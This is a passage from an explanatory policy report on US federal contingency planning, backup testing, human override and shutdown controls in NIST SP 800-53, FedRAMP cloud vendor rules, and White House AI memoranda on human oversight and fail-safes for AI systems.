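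CP-9(2), which applies only to high-impact systems, requires staff to restore selected functions from a sample of backup information when they test the contingency plan. CP-4(2) also requires a test at the alternate processing site for high-impact systems. CP-4(4) requires the most demanding test, a full recovery and reconstitution of the system to a known state, but NIST does not include this enhancement in any control baseline.

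An agency with a moderate-impact system could therefore comply by checking some backup files and holding a tabletop exercise, without restarting the system from its backups. The requirements are even weaker for low-impact systems. CP-9(1) doesn't apply to them, so an agency might never check that it can read their backups.

Early text of NIST's 2010 guide included two statements that moderate- and high-impact systems needed a functional test every year. NIST deleted both in May 2010 and explained in its list of changes that such a test "is not a requirement".

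### How one agency fills in the blanks

The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Contingency Planning (CP) Standard* (2025) sets the values that these controls leave blank. It covers all the department's systems, including those that contractors and cloud vendors run.

| What NIST leaves to the agency | The department's choice |
|---|---|
| Which components' user data to back up (CP-9) | All components in the authorization boundary |
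| How often to back up (CP-9) | Daily incremental and monthly full backups, or a frequency that fits the recovery objectives |
| How often to test backups (CP-9(1)) | At least once each fiscal year |
| How to test the plan at low impact (CP-4) | Tabletop exercise every year |
| How to test the plan at moderate impact (CP-4) | Tabletop or functional exercise every year |
| How to test the plan at high impact (CP-4) | Full-scale functional exercise every year, including a switch to the alternate location |
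| How soon to recover (CP-10) | Whatever each system's own plan and business impact analysis specify |

A full backup copies everything, while an incremental backup usually copies only what has changed since the previous backup. Incremental backups save space but make restoration more complicated. If the full backup is from the first of the month and a disk fails on the 28th, staff may need the full copy and up to 27 incremental ones. If the copy from the 14th is damaged, they may be able to restore reliably only to the 13th. Annual tests could easily miss such damage.

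The daily schedule isn't a firm minimum either, because the standard also allows backups "at a frequency consistent with" the recovery objectives. The owner of a system with a one-week recovery point objective can therefore make weekly copies. The recovery time objective comes from each system's business impact analysis, a study of which functions depend on the system and how long they can do without it. The public therefore can't tell from the standard how quickly the department must restore a particular system, such as one for student loans.

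The department goes beyond NIST's baselines in some places. It requires a separate disaster recovery plan for most moderate- and high-impact systems. For "EO-critical" software, a category of especially important software that grew out of a 2021 executive order, staff must practice restoring backups and be ready to recover the data at any time. This rule applies to moderate- and high-impact systems, whereas NIST's requirement to restore functions from a sample of backups applies only to high-impact ones.

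Its treatment of cloud software is more lenient. The March 2025 revision clarified that the department does not require disaster recovery testing for cloud providers, shared services, or systems that depend on software as a service (SaaS) or platform as a service (PaaS). In SaaS, the vendor runs a finished application, such as a case management program. In PaaS, the vendor runs the underlying machines and tools, and the agency builds its own application on top.

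The exemption covers only the disaster recovery plan. Owners of these systems must still test the ordinary contingency plan and enter the test dates in the department's tracking tool, although cloud providers need not upload the evidence there. The backup rules have no general exception for cloud systems.

The exemption makes some sense, because an agency can't normally shut down a vendor's data center as a test. But even if a vendor can restore its service after an outage, the department may not be able to recover records that its own staff or software changed by mistake. The gap seems larger for PaaS, where the department is responsible for an application that the vendor didn't write. CP-2(7), which requires an agency to coordinate its contingency plan with those of outside providers, could help, but NIST doesn't include it in any control baseline.

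The department also gives new systems extra time. It wants a system to run stably for at least six months before its first disaster recovery test, which must take place within one year of the initial authorization to operate. A system can therefore hold live records for most of a year before anyone tests its disaster recovery plan. Owners who want an exception to the standard that adds risk must submit a form justifying it and describing any substitute safeguards. The department's chief information security officer decides whether to approve the exception.

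### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

FISMA requires each agency's inspector general to review the agency's security program every year, and recent reviews include several findings on contingency planning. The most serious come from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 45% of the department's high-impact systems did not have their annual functional exercise and that, across all impact levels, 43% of systems had not completed annual testing.

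CliftonLarsonAllen, the accounting firm that carried out the audit for the inspector general, took those percentages from data that VA supplied. It also examined a sample of 24 systems at 11 facilities and in VA's cloud. The firm found that VA had comprehensive backup policies but applied them inconsistently across the sample and did not consistently test whether it could restore backup data. The resulting recommendation, to make backups periodically and test them, was one of only two new ones out of 19.

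A missed test does not prove that a recovery would fail, but the auditors also found that several disruptions of VA's network and key applications lasted longer than VA's own recovery time objectives. They repeated recommendations from earlier years to fix this and to update and test contingency plans.

The auditors also found that VA's inventory was incomplete. VA had matched about 95% of its network to specific system boundaries, but many of the remaining components were servers that performed significant or critical functions. It is hard to write a recovery plan for a server without knowing which system it belongs to. The auditors warned that incomplete inventories could slow the restoration of critical services.

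VA rejected all the recommendations. Its deputy secretary argued that the contingency planning recommendations did not reflect the maturity of VA's program, and that existing safeguards already made long outages and failed recoveries less likely. He also pointed to a new planning tool and milestones for 2026. The auditors acknowledged some improvement but replied that the 2025 data did not support some of VA's claims about those safeguards. They finished their fieldwork in October 2025, so the figures don't reflect any later progress.

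The Small Business Administration's inspector general rated the agency's contingency planning "defined" for fiscal year 2025, FedScoop reported. That is the second of five levels and means an agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently.

The problems at the Office of Personnel Management were smaller. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found six contingency plan tests past their annual deadline. Two were for high value assets, the government's term for systems especially important to protect. The same audit examined 55 systems for a different requirement, so six is probably a fairly small share. OPM agreed to test all its plans annually.

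CP-4 leaves the testing frequency blank, so the yearly deadline that OPM missed came from its own policy. If OPM's policy had required a test every two years, a plan last tested 18 months earlier would have been on schedule.

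## Do the security controls let a person approve, stop or override an automated action?

NIST's catalog has controls for approving an action in advance, overriding an automated block and shutting a system down, but agencies can leave out nearly all of them. Eight of the nine most relevant controls are in no control baseline, and the ninth, SC-24, applies only to high-impact systems.

The table lists those nine controls, one related optional control (SI-7(16)), and the required controls that partly serve the same purpose. The last column shows when each control takes effect relative to the automated action.

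| Control | What it does | Impact levels that require it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Makes two people approve selected commands or actions | None | Before |
| CM-5(4) | Makes two people approve and carry out selected system changes | None | Before |
| CP-9(7) | Makes two people approve the deletion of selected backups | None | Before |
| AC-3(10) | Lets selected staff override access controls | None | After the system refuses access |
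| SI-10(1) | Lets selected staff override input checks | None | After the system rejects an input |
| IR-4(5) | Disables the system automatically | None | During |
| CP-12 | Restricts the system to a safe mode | None | During |
| SI-17 | Sets steps to follow when something fails | None | During or after |
| SC-24 | Makes the system fail into a known state | High | During |
| SI-7(16) | Limits how long a process runs unsupervised | None | During |
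| CM-3 | Makes staff approve configuration changes | Moderate, high | Before |
| AC-5 | Divides sensitive duties among different people | Moderate, high | Before |
| AC-2(3) | Disables certain accounts within a set time | Moderate, high | During or after |
| PE-10 | Provides an emergency power shutoff | Moderate, high | During |
| IR-4 | Contains security incidents and recovers from them | All | During and after |
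| SI-7(5) | Responds automatically to unauthorized changes | High | After |
| SC-7(18) | Keeps the network boundary secure if its equipment fails | High | During |

None of the mandatory controls specifically requires an agency to have a person approve a program's individual decisions, or to have a way to halt one program while the rest of the system keeps running.

### Overrides that get past a block

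AC-3(10) calls for "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms". The agency decides who may use the override and under what conditions. NIST explains that an agency might need one when there is a threat to human life or to the agency's ability to carry out critical work. For example, a patient might arrive unconscious at a veterans' hospital when the doctor on duty has no permission to open the patient's file. The override lets the doctor open it anyway, and the system records who did so.

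The override in AC-3(10) is much narrower than the power to override a decision. In the benefits agency from the earlier example, it might let a supervisor open a case that the system had locked and correct it. But it wouldn't stop the eligibility program or set aside findings the program had already made.

NIST once gave manual override more prominence. AC-3, which requires systems to enforce access permissions, applies at every impact level. In older guidance for that control, NIST told agencies to consider a "controlled, audited, and manual override" for emergencies, according to Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement*. NIST later made the override a separate enhancement. In the catalog's previous revision, which CSF Tools' *AC-3* reproduces, the enhancement was already outside every baseline, and NIST didn't ask agencies to specify who could use the override. It now does,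 which should make misuse easier to spot.

SI-10, which applies to moderate- and high-impact systems, requires a system to check that its inputs are valid. SI-10(1) requires a "manual override capability" for the inputs that the agency specifies, restricts it to authorized people and requires a record of each use. For example, a check might reject any household with more than 15 members, and an authorized caseworker could override it to enter a family of 16. SI-10(1) does not cover what the program then does with the information.

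An input override can also let someone bypass a useful check. Suppose the benefits agency's system had blocked any new income limit lower than the old one. It would have rejected the mistyped limit of $2,088, but an employee who trusted the change request could have used the override to enter it anyway.

### Approval by two people

Of the controls in the catalog, AC-3(2) comes closest to requiring human approval of an automated action. It requires "dual authorization", or approval by two authorized people, for privileged commands and any other actions the agency specifies. An agency could apply it to any run that closes more than 100 cases, so that the program has to wait for both approvals. CM-5(4) requires dual authorization for changes to system components. CP-9(7) requires it for deleting backups, so that one person, or one program using one account, can't destroy the copies needed for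 recovery. Similar enhancements cover audit records (AU-9(5)) and the wiping of storage media (MP-6(7)). NIST includes none of the five in any baseline.

### Stopping and failing safely

IR-4(5) requires a capability that automatically disables a system when it detects a type of security violation that the agency has specified. The discussion says serious software errors can be violations, so an agency could list a program making far too many adverse findings as one. But IR-4(5) disables the whole system, so stopping the faulty program would also lock out caseworkers. The discussion warns that this may conflict with plans for keeping essential functions going.

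CP-12 is a less drastic control, under which the system enters a safe mode with restricted functions when it detects conditions that the agency has set. A benefits system in safe mode might accept new applications and let caseworkers read files, but block any change to a person's eligibility. The examples in the control's discussion are military operations, spaceflight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where switching everything off could be more dangerous than continuing with limits.

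SI-17 requires an agency to match possible failures with fail-safe procedures and follow those procedures when the failures occur. The current wording, in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SI-17*, lets the agency define both the failures and the procedures. Tenable's *Fail-Safe Procedures* has an older version with examples, such as responding to a loss of communication between critical components by alerting an operator with instructions to shut down processes, restart the system, restore its settings or do nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes right, since leaving a case open after a dropped connection is better than closing it by mistake. But because SI-17 allows this, an agency can adopt it without arranging for anything to stop.

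SC-24 is the only one of the nine controls that a baseline includes. It requires a system to fail into a known state. The agency specifies that state, the failures and components it applies to, and the information the system must preserve. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* includes NIST's explanation that failing into a safe state can prevent injuries and property damage.

Suppose the eligibility program runs on a high-impact system and its server crashes after the program has marked 500 people ineligible. Under SC-24, the agency might have specified a state in which no further findings take effect, and required the system to preserve its place in the run. Staff would then know which 500 records to check. SC-24 doesn't apply if the program marks all 8,000 people without a crash.

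IR-4(5), CP-12, SI-17 and SC-24 depend on the conditions the agency writes down. Most agencies will think of crashes, lost connections and break-ins, but a program applying the wrong income limit causes none of those. To catch that error, the agency needs a condition based on results. If the system finds about 300 people ineligible on a normal night, the agency could set it to stop at 900 and alert someone. The faulty run would then have reached 900 people instead of 8,000.

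A time limit would be less useful here. SI-7(16) prohibits a process from running unsupervised for longer than the agency allows. If the nightly run usually takes 40 minutes, a 60-minute limit would catch a program stuck in a loop, but not one that wrote wrong findings at its usual speed.

### What the baselines do require

For most agencies, the practical way to stop a program is to disable the account it runs under. AC-2, which applies at every impact level, requires agencies to create, monitor and disable accounts. NIST's account types include system and service accounts, which programs often use.

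For systems rated moderate impact or higher, AC-2(3) requires the agency to disable accounts by a deadline it sets once they have expired, fallen out of use, lost their connection to a user or violated agency policy. If the agency chose 24 hours, staff could comply and still disable the eligibility program's account long after the overnight run had finished. The deadline might not apply if the program correctly followed an approved but mistaken rule, because it might not have violated agency policy.

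AC-2(13), which also starts at moderate impact, requires an agency to disable a person's account soon after discovering that the person poses a significant risk. NIST describes such people as those who intend to cause harm or whom an adversary will use to cause it, a description that doesn't fit a malfunctioning program well.

A program may keep running even after staff promptly disable its account, because some systems check permission only when the program opens a resource such as a database. In its discussion of AC-3(8), on revoking access, NIST notes that a revocation may not take effect until the user or program next opens or tries to access the item, and that agencies need another method if they must cut off access at once. AC-2(6) can cover immediate changes to permissions during a session. Neither AC-3(8) nor AC-2(6) is in any baseline.

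IR-4 requires every system to have a process for handling incidents, including containing them. Containment could include stopping a program, but it is less clear whether a faulty but authorized run counts as an incident. FISMA's definition covers events that endanger information or a system "without lawful authority", and also violations of law or security policy. The eligibility program had authority to write to the database, so its run may not meet the first part of the definition. But wrongly ending people's benefits could violate the law governing those benefits, which would meet the second part. As with the contingency plan, an agency can remove the doubt by listing faulty automated changes in its incident response plan.

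PE-10 requires an emergency power shutoff that authorized staff can reach. It is meant for places such as server rooms and suits a fire or an electrical fault better than a software error, because it would also cut power to anything else on the same supply. The benefits agency might also drop PE-10 through tailoring, because the control supports only availability.

For high-impact systems, SI-7(5) requires an automatic response, such as a shutdown, when the system finds an integrity violation. SI-7 is for detecting unauthorized changes, so a wrong value from an authorized program probably wouldn't trigger the response. SC-7(18), which also applies only to high-impact systems, requires that equipment such as firewalls not leave the network open when it fails.

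CM-3 and AC-5 apply before an automated action takes place. Under CM-3, staff approve a new version of the eligibility program or its rule file, but they don't review what the program later decides. AC-5 requires agencies to identify duties that different individuals should perform and to set access permissions to match. An agency might bar the employee who closes a case from also stopping the payment. If one program does both jobs, that separation disappears. AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, so it doesn't clearly require the agency to split the program's permissions, although the agency could.

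### How an optional control becomes binding

An agency can add an optional control to a single system through tailoring. This usually takes four steps:

1. A risk assessment finds that the baseline leaves too much risk, such as the risk of a program closing thousands of cases by mistake.
2. The agency selects a control that addresses it, perhaps AC-3(2).
3. It fills in the blanks, for example by requiring two approvals for any run that closes more than 100 cases.
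4. It records the control in the system's security plan, which the authorizing official reviews.

Once dual authorization is in the plan, the agency has to implement it like any other control there. The insider threats that the baselines leave out could be a reason to add it, since NIST describes dual authorization as a way to reduce the risk from them.

An overlay can add a control to many systems at once and fill in the control's blanks. NIST suggests overlays for particular technologies, types of system and threats, including insider threats, and gives its guide to industrial control systems as an example. Safe modes and fail-safe procedures are easier to define for those systems, because an operator can often say which position of a valve is safe.

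Technical standards for a type of product can have a similar effect. ATO Pathways' *The UEM server must employ an audited override of automated access control* reproduces a rule from a security requirements guide for servers that manage phones, laptops and other devices. The rule repeats the wording of AC-3(10) almost exactly but makes it mandatory for products that must meet the guide. The organization still defines the conditions for using the override.

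Agency policy is the third way to require a control. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System Access Controls (AC) Standard* (2023) combines NIST's controls with the department's existing policies and fills in the values that NIST leaves for agencies to set. The department's configuration standard also requires controls that no baseline includes. An agency head who wanted two people to approve every mass closure of cases could add AC-3(2) to such a standard for all the systems it covers.

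Rules outside the security framework can also give an agency a reason to use a control. For example, the White House's AI memorandum requires a fail-safe for high-impact AI, and an agency could use SI-17 to help provide one.

### Should these controls stay optional?

Most of the catalog's access controls are optional, not just overrides and approvals. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 147 entries in the access control family, including 16 that NIST has withdrawn. The high baseline includes 46 of the remaining 131, about 35%. NIST also designed the baselines for general-purpose systems. A safe mode makes sense for a system that pays benefits but would add little to a website that only publishes office opening hours.

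Cost is another reason. If two people each spent two minutes on every one of the 8,000 findings, their review would take:

8,000 × 2 people × 2 minutes = 32,000 minutes, or about 533 hours

No agency could do that every night. Delay can also be dangerous, so NIST tells agencies to weigh the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. If a program is releasing too much water from a dam, the operator shouldn't have to find a colleague before closing the gate.

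These controls can also be misused. Someone who steals a supervisor's password could use an override to open files the system would otherwise protect. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic shutdown could set it off and leave the agency unable to work. Audit records help investigators afterwards but don't prevent the misuse.

However, the staff time required depends heavily on how an agency fills in the control's blanks. It comes to 533 hours if two people review every finding. If they review only unusually large runs, they might spend half an hour checking a sample of the 8,000 cases, and even a small sample would probably have revealed that every rejected household had an income just above $2,088. The risk of delay comes mostly from requiring two people to approve an emergency stop, so an agency can require two approvals to start a mass closure and let any one person on duty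 halt it.

An agency has to justify in writing why it dropped a baseline control, but it has nothing to record if it never considers an optional control outside the baselines. An official could therefore authorize the benefits system without anyone having asked who can stop the nightly run, and the security plan would still look complete.

Adding SI-17 to the moderate baseline would probably be the easiest way to make agencies consider whether a person can intervene in an automated action, because each agency could choose failures and procedures that suit its system. Some would require only an alert to the operator, but they would still have to name failures in advance, and an assessor could ask why a sudden rise in adverse findings wasn't one of them. The argument for requiring AC-3(10) is much weaker, since many systems have no emergency in which staff need to bypass the access controls.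 An overlay for systems that change many people's records at once would be more precise than a new baseline requirement, because it could add SI-17 and AC-3(2) where a mistake spreads quickly without also requiring them for a website that lists opening hours.

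## What must cloud vendors provide under FedRAMP and federal contracts?

A cloud vendor that sells to federal agencies must back up its service, test whether it can recover, and tell customers about major changes. FedRAMP doesn't require the vendor to let an agency refuse a change or go back to an earlier version. The vendor also doesn't have to reverse what an agency's own staff or software did with valid permissions. An agency that wants any of these protections has to negotiate them in the contract.

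### One review for many agencies

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, dates from 2011 and is part of the General Services Administration. It saves agencies from each examining the same cloud service from scratch. The vendor assembles one package of security evidence, including an independent assessment, and any agency that wants the service can use that package. Each agency then decides whether to authorize its own system that relies on the service, so agencies can reach different decisions from the same evidence.

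FedRAMP now calls a successful review a certification instead of an authorization because too many people thought an authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. The benefits agency from the earlier example would still need its own authorization to operate and its own contingency plan if it moved its case database to a certified service.

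Certification classes have also replaced the impact levels. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high baselines. Class A is for lighter uses such as pilots and testing, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. The class describes the vendor's service, and the agency must still rate the impact level of its own system.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

FedRAMP has two types of certification. The older type, Revision 5 (Rev5), uses the SP 800-53 controls directly. FedRAMP launched the newer type, 20x, in 2025 and intends it to replace Rev5. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 cover both.

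New 20x certifications have had to follow the Consolidated Rules since 4 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). For existing certifications and new Rev5 ones, most of the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and some have grace periods after that. Until then, vendors with Rev5 certifications may be following different backup rules, depending on whether they have adopted the new version early. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, lists no changes to the recovery requirements or notice periods described below.

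FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. The 20x route isn't yet open to Class D services. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP planned a pilot for them in the first half of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027).

### Most of the blanks are blank again

FedRAMP used to set many of the values that NIST leaves to each organization, but the Consolidated Rules remove most of them. The table shows what remains for the main rollback and recovery controls, based on FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* and its matching page on configuration management. Each control also applies to all higher classes.

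| Control | What the vendor must do | Starts at | Value that FedRAMP sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier baseline configurations | Class B does not apply; Class C | None |
| CP-2(3) | Plan to resume functions by a deadline | Class C | The time in the service level agreement |
| CP-4 | Test the contingency plan | Class B | None |
| CP-9 | Back up data and documentation | Class B | None |
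| CP-9(1) | Test the backups | Class C | None |
| CP-10 | Recover to a known state by a deadline | Class B | None |
| CP-10(4) | Restore components by a deadline | Class D | A time consistent with the service level agreement |

FedRAMP leaves two of the recovery deadlines to the vendor and its customer, who set them in the service level agreement, the part of their contract that gives measurable targets for the service.

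The older rules were more specific about backups. Cloudaware's *CP-9 System Backup (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the legacy text for high-impact services, shows that vendors had to make incremental backups daily and full backups weekly. They also had to keep at least three copies, one of them online, or provide an equivalent alternative. The three-copy rule applied to low-impact services too. Cloudaware's *CP-9(1) Testing for Reliability and Integrity (M)(H)* shows that vendors had to test backups of moderate-impact services at least once a year. But even the older text of CM-2(3) left blank the number of earlier configurations to keep.

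The rule didn't specify whether the three copies had to come from different dates. Full backups from three successive Sundays would let staff restore data from at least two weeks earlier, while three copies of the same backup would all contain any wrong values in it.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives two main reasons for dropping the values. Many came from older military and homeland security standards that predated commercial cloud services. The minimums had also become targets. If the rule was "every 30 days", vendors wrote 30 days in their security plans even when they did the job daily. Vendors must now record what they actually do, so that FedRAMP and agencies can review it.

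This should make the documents more accurate, but it also removes a minimum requirement. A vendor could now specify weekly backups under CP-9, and an agency that can lose at most 24 hours of work would have to notice the mismatch before signing. FedRAMP hopes that vendors will compete on quality, which will work better for agencies that compare backup schedules than for those that only check whether a service is certified.

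FedRAMP's baselines differ from NIST's in a few places. From Class C upwards, FedRAMP requires vendors to limit who can change the live system (CM-5(5)), which NIST leaves optional. But no FedRAMP class requires safe mode (CP-12), two-person approval for deleting backups (CP-9(7)) or a full recovery test (CP-4(4)). FedRAMP also leaves out CP-2(7), which would make vendors coordinate their contingency plans with those of their suppliers. This omission could matter for an AI service that depends on another company's model.

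### What 20x asks for instead

Under Rev5, a vendor documents how it implements each control. Under 20x, a vendor must show, with more automated evidence, that it achieves the results described in short statements called Key Security Indicators. The table paraphrases the four indicators in FedRAMP's *Recovery Planning* (2026) and the four in *Change Management* (2026). The last column gives some of the SP 800-53 controls that FedRAMP lists as related.

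| Indicator | What the vendor must show | Related controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing Recovery Objectives | It sets recovery time and recovery point objectives and persistently reviews them | CP-2(3), CP-10 |
| Aligning Recovery Plan | It persistently reviews whether its recovery plans fit those objectives | CP-2, CP-10 |
| Aligning Backups with Objectives | It persistently reviews whether its backups fit those objectives | CM-2(3), CP-9, CP-10 |
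| Testing Recovery Capabilities | It persistently tests whether it can recover in line with those objectives | CP-4, CP-9(1), CP-10 |
| Logging Changes | It logs and monitors changes to the service | CM-3, CM-6 |
| Redeploying vs Modifying | It redeploys version-controlled resources rather than editing them directly, wherever reasonable | CM-2, CM-3, CM-5 |
| Reviewing Change Procedures | It persistently reviews whether its change procedures work | CM-3, CM-9 |
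| Validating Throughout Deployment | It automatically tests changes throughout deployment | CM-3(2), CM-4(2) |

The FedRAMP 20x indicator on recovery testing looks stronger than CP-4. A vendor could meet CP-4 with an occasional tabletop exercise, but under 20x it must persistently test its "capability to recover", which is hard to show without restoring something. The indicator doesn't set a testing interval, though.

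The indicator on recovery objectives is less helpful to agencies, because the vendor reviews the objectives against "the provider's business needs and capabilities". If the benefits agency can tolerate losing only one hour of work and the vendor's recovery point objective is 24 hours, the vendor can satisfy all four recovery indicators and still fall far short of what the agency needs.

None of the eight indicators explicitly requires a vendor to keep earlier versions of its configuration. FedRAMP lists CM-2(3) only as a control related to backups. In practice, the indicator on redeployment may do more for rollback than CM-2(3). Staff who follow it change a copy of a rule file in a version control system, which stores each version, and install the file from there instead of editing it on a live server. To go back, they install the previous version the same way. This works for programs and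 settings, but not for case records.

Class A services have to meet far fewer requirements. Their set in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes change logging but none of the four recovery indicators. An agency that tries out an AI tool on a Class A service should therefore keep its own copy of any records the tool can alter.

### When the vendor changes the service

Vendors with Rev5 certifications traditionally had to ask the government's permission before making a significant change. The White House's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, M-24-15, instead calls for "an agile deployment lifecycle that does not require advance Government approval", as quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*. In February 2026, FedRAMP gave Rev5 vendors the option of giving notice of a change rather than asking permission (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). The notice rules become mandatory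 for existing certifications on 1 January 2027, with a grace period for Rev5 until 1 June.

How much notice a customer gets depends on how the vendor classifies the change under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches and added capacity, need no formal notice.
- Adaptive changes are less regular but don't bring significant new security risks. The vendor must tell customers within 10 business days after finishing.
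- Transformative changes alter the service's risks or what customers must do. The vendor must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must also report within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 business days of verifying the result.

A change to the certification class requires a new assessment. In an emergency, the vendor can make even a transformative change first and provide the notices afterwards. This exception could help customers when a vendor needs to withdraw a bad update quickly.

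Each notice must explain the reason for the change and its effect on customers, and include the vendor's impact analysis and the approver's name. It doesn't have to include a plan for reversing the change. The vendor must keep 12 months of notices available, which could help an agency work out when its results started to go wrong.

The rules for the 20x pilot in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) required vendors to let customers opt out of transformative changes "whenever feasible". The version FedRAMP updated in April 2026 no longer included that requirement, and neither do the current rules. FedRAMP may have dropped it because it wants vendors to stop building separate government versions of their services. A vendor that lets one agency stay on an old version has to run and secure two versions.

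FedRAMP can still make a vendor delay changes or seek approval as part of a formal corrective action plan. An individual agency has no similar power under these rules. It can stop using the service, but that is a drastic step if its live case records are there. A preview of the rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) required an agency to tell FedRAMP if serious concerns might lead it to stop using a service.

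### Replacing the AI model behind a service

Suppose the benefits agency uses a cloud service in which an AI model reads pay slips and enters each household's income. The vendor wants to replace the model with a newer one. FedRAMP's examples cover adding models and AI capabilities, but not this exact case, so the vendor has to choose the closest category.

If the new model runs inside the same approved service, the change is probably adaptive. FedRAMP gives the example of adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services. The agency might then learn about the replacement only after the new model has been at work for two weeks. If the vendor finishes on Monday the 1st, its notice is due by Monday the 15th, assuming no holidays. Suppose the model reads 500 pay slips each business day and gets 2% wrong:

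10 business days × 500 pay slips × 2% = 100 wrong incomes before the notice is due

If the vendor sends the pay slips to another company's model for the first time, or trains a model on them in a new way, the change is probably transformative, since FedRAMP's examples include integrating a new third-party service and training on federal customer data. The agency would get about six weeks' notice, enough time to collect pay slips with known incomes and, if the vendor provides access, test the new model on them, but it couldn't insist on keeping the old model.

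Weekly model updates seem better classified as "adaptive" changes than as routine ones, which need no notice. One of FedRAMP's examples of a routine change is replacing a component with a better version of the same thing, "running in the exact same way", but a new model can give different answers to the same input. A vendor might still argue that its updates are routine, because FedRAMP's examples also include normal improvements that are part of a regular development cycle. The vendor makes the initial decision but must keep records of its evaluation for FedRAMP to inspect.

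These categories are mainly about security and customers' responsibilities, so they don't reflect how much a change affects decisions. A new model that is as secure as the old one but misreads a common type of pay slip could do more harm than a well-planned move to another data center, yet the move is classed as transformative and requires six weeks' notice. Vendors must report some security incidents in as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A model that misreads pay slips without a break-in or outage may not trigger that deadline.

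### Who repairs what

The vendor is responsible for the service, and the agency for how it uses the service. A typical division of the work looks like this, although the details depend on the product and the contract:

| What went wrong | Vendor's job | Agency's job |
|---|---|---|
| A data center failed | Restore the service and its data | Continue essential work by hand and re-enter lost work |
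| The vendor's update broke a calculation | Correct or reverse the update | Find and correct the affected decisions |
| An agency employee entered the wrong income limit | Usually none | Restore the limit and correct the cases |
| The agency's AI agent closed the wrong cases | Usually none | Stop the agent, reopen the cases and send missed payments |

In the last two cases, the service worked as designed. The vendor's system received valid instructions from an authorized account, so the vendor can reasonably say it has nothing to recover from.

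The vendor's backups may not help much either. Many cloud services keep several customers' records in one database. If the benefits agency's AI agent wrongly closes 3,000 cases on Thursday, restoring the whole database from Wednesday's copy would also erase a day's work by every other customer. The agency needs the vendor to extract only the agency's records from the backup or supply a journal of their old values. The Rev5 controls and the 20x indicators on recovery don't specifically require either.

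Vendors used to list their duties and the customer's in a standard document called a customer responsibility matrix. The Consolidated Rules replace it with a Secure Configuration Guide, which gives vendors more freedom over the format. FedRAMP says it will work with agencies on standard baselines that separate the responsibilities clearly. Until those exist, an agency comparing two services may have to read two differently organized guides to find out who can restore a deleted record.

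### What to put in the contract

Because FedRAMP leaves some recovery deadlines to the service level agreement, the contract determines much of what an agency can demand. Many such agreements concentrate on availability. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes

A service that ran all month with 3,000 wrongly closed cases would meet that target. To be able to undo such changes, the benefits agency could ask for terms like these:

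- The vendor restores selected records to a chosen time, without affecting other records, within eight hours of a request.
- The service keeps the old value of every changed record for 90 days, along with the account that changed it and the time.
- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before replacing an AI model and keeps the old one available for 60 days afterwards.
- The agency receives a complete copy of its data every night in a format that other software can read.

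The White House's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, told agencies to guard against dependence on a single vendor, including by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. A nightly copy kept for that purpose can also serve as a backup outside the vendor's control.

The term on old models would probably be the hardest to get. Running two models costs the vendor more, and if another company owns the old one, that company may retire it regardless of what the vendor promised. An agency that can't get this term could instead require the vendor to switch off the AI feature on request, so that caseworkers can enter incomes by hand while they test the replacement.

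## What human oversight, fail-safes and appeals do the White House AI memoranda require?

When AI heavily influences a serious decision, the current White House memorandum, M-25-21, requires the agency to provide suitable human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, and a chance for the affected person to get a human review and appeal. The agency must also stop using AI that doesn't meet these requirements. M-25-21 qualifies many of these duties with phrases such as "when appropriate" and omits several duties that its 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, contained. Neither memorandum requires an agency to reverse every wrong decision that a faulty AI system has made.

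### The power to switch AI off

Federal policy on switching off AI is older than both memoranda. *Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020) gave civilian agencies nine principles for using AI. Under the principle on regular monitoring, agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use or with the order.

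The order doesn't define "supersede," "disengage" or "deactivate." At the benefits agency in the earlier example, superseding a model could mean letting a caseworker's finding replace the model's. Disengaging it could mean cutting its connection to the case database while it keeps running, and deactivating it would mean turning it off. The order doesn't mention restoring records that the model has already changed.

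In his order, Trump wrote that agencies "shall" test their AI regularly, but he used "should" for the mechanisms that stop it, and "should" reads more like advice. However, he also wrote that agencies "shall adhere" to all nine principles. The order excludes the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, independent regulators and AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

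Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that neither President Biden nor President Trump rescinded the order. M-25-21 still requires agencies to keep their use of AI trustworthy, secure and accountable in accordance with the order, and also covers the independent regulators that the order left out.

NIST included the same idea in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. The outcome numbered Manage 2.4 repeats the order's three verbs and adds that organizations should assign responsibility for using them. The suggested actions in NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, are more practical than anything in the order or the memoranda:

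- Set thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system.
- Plan for a backup system so that work can continue.
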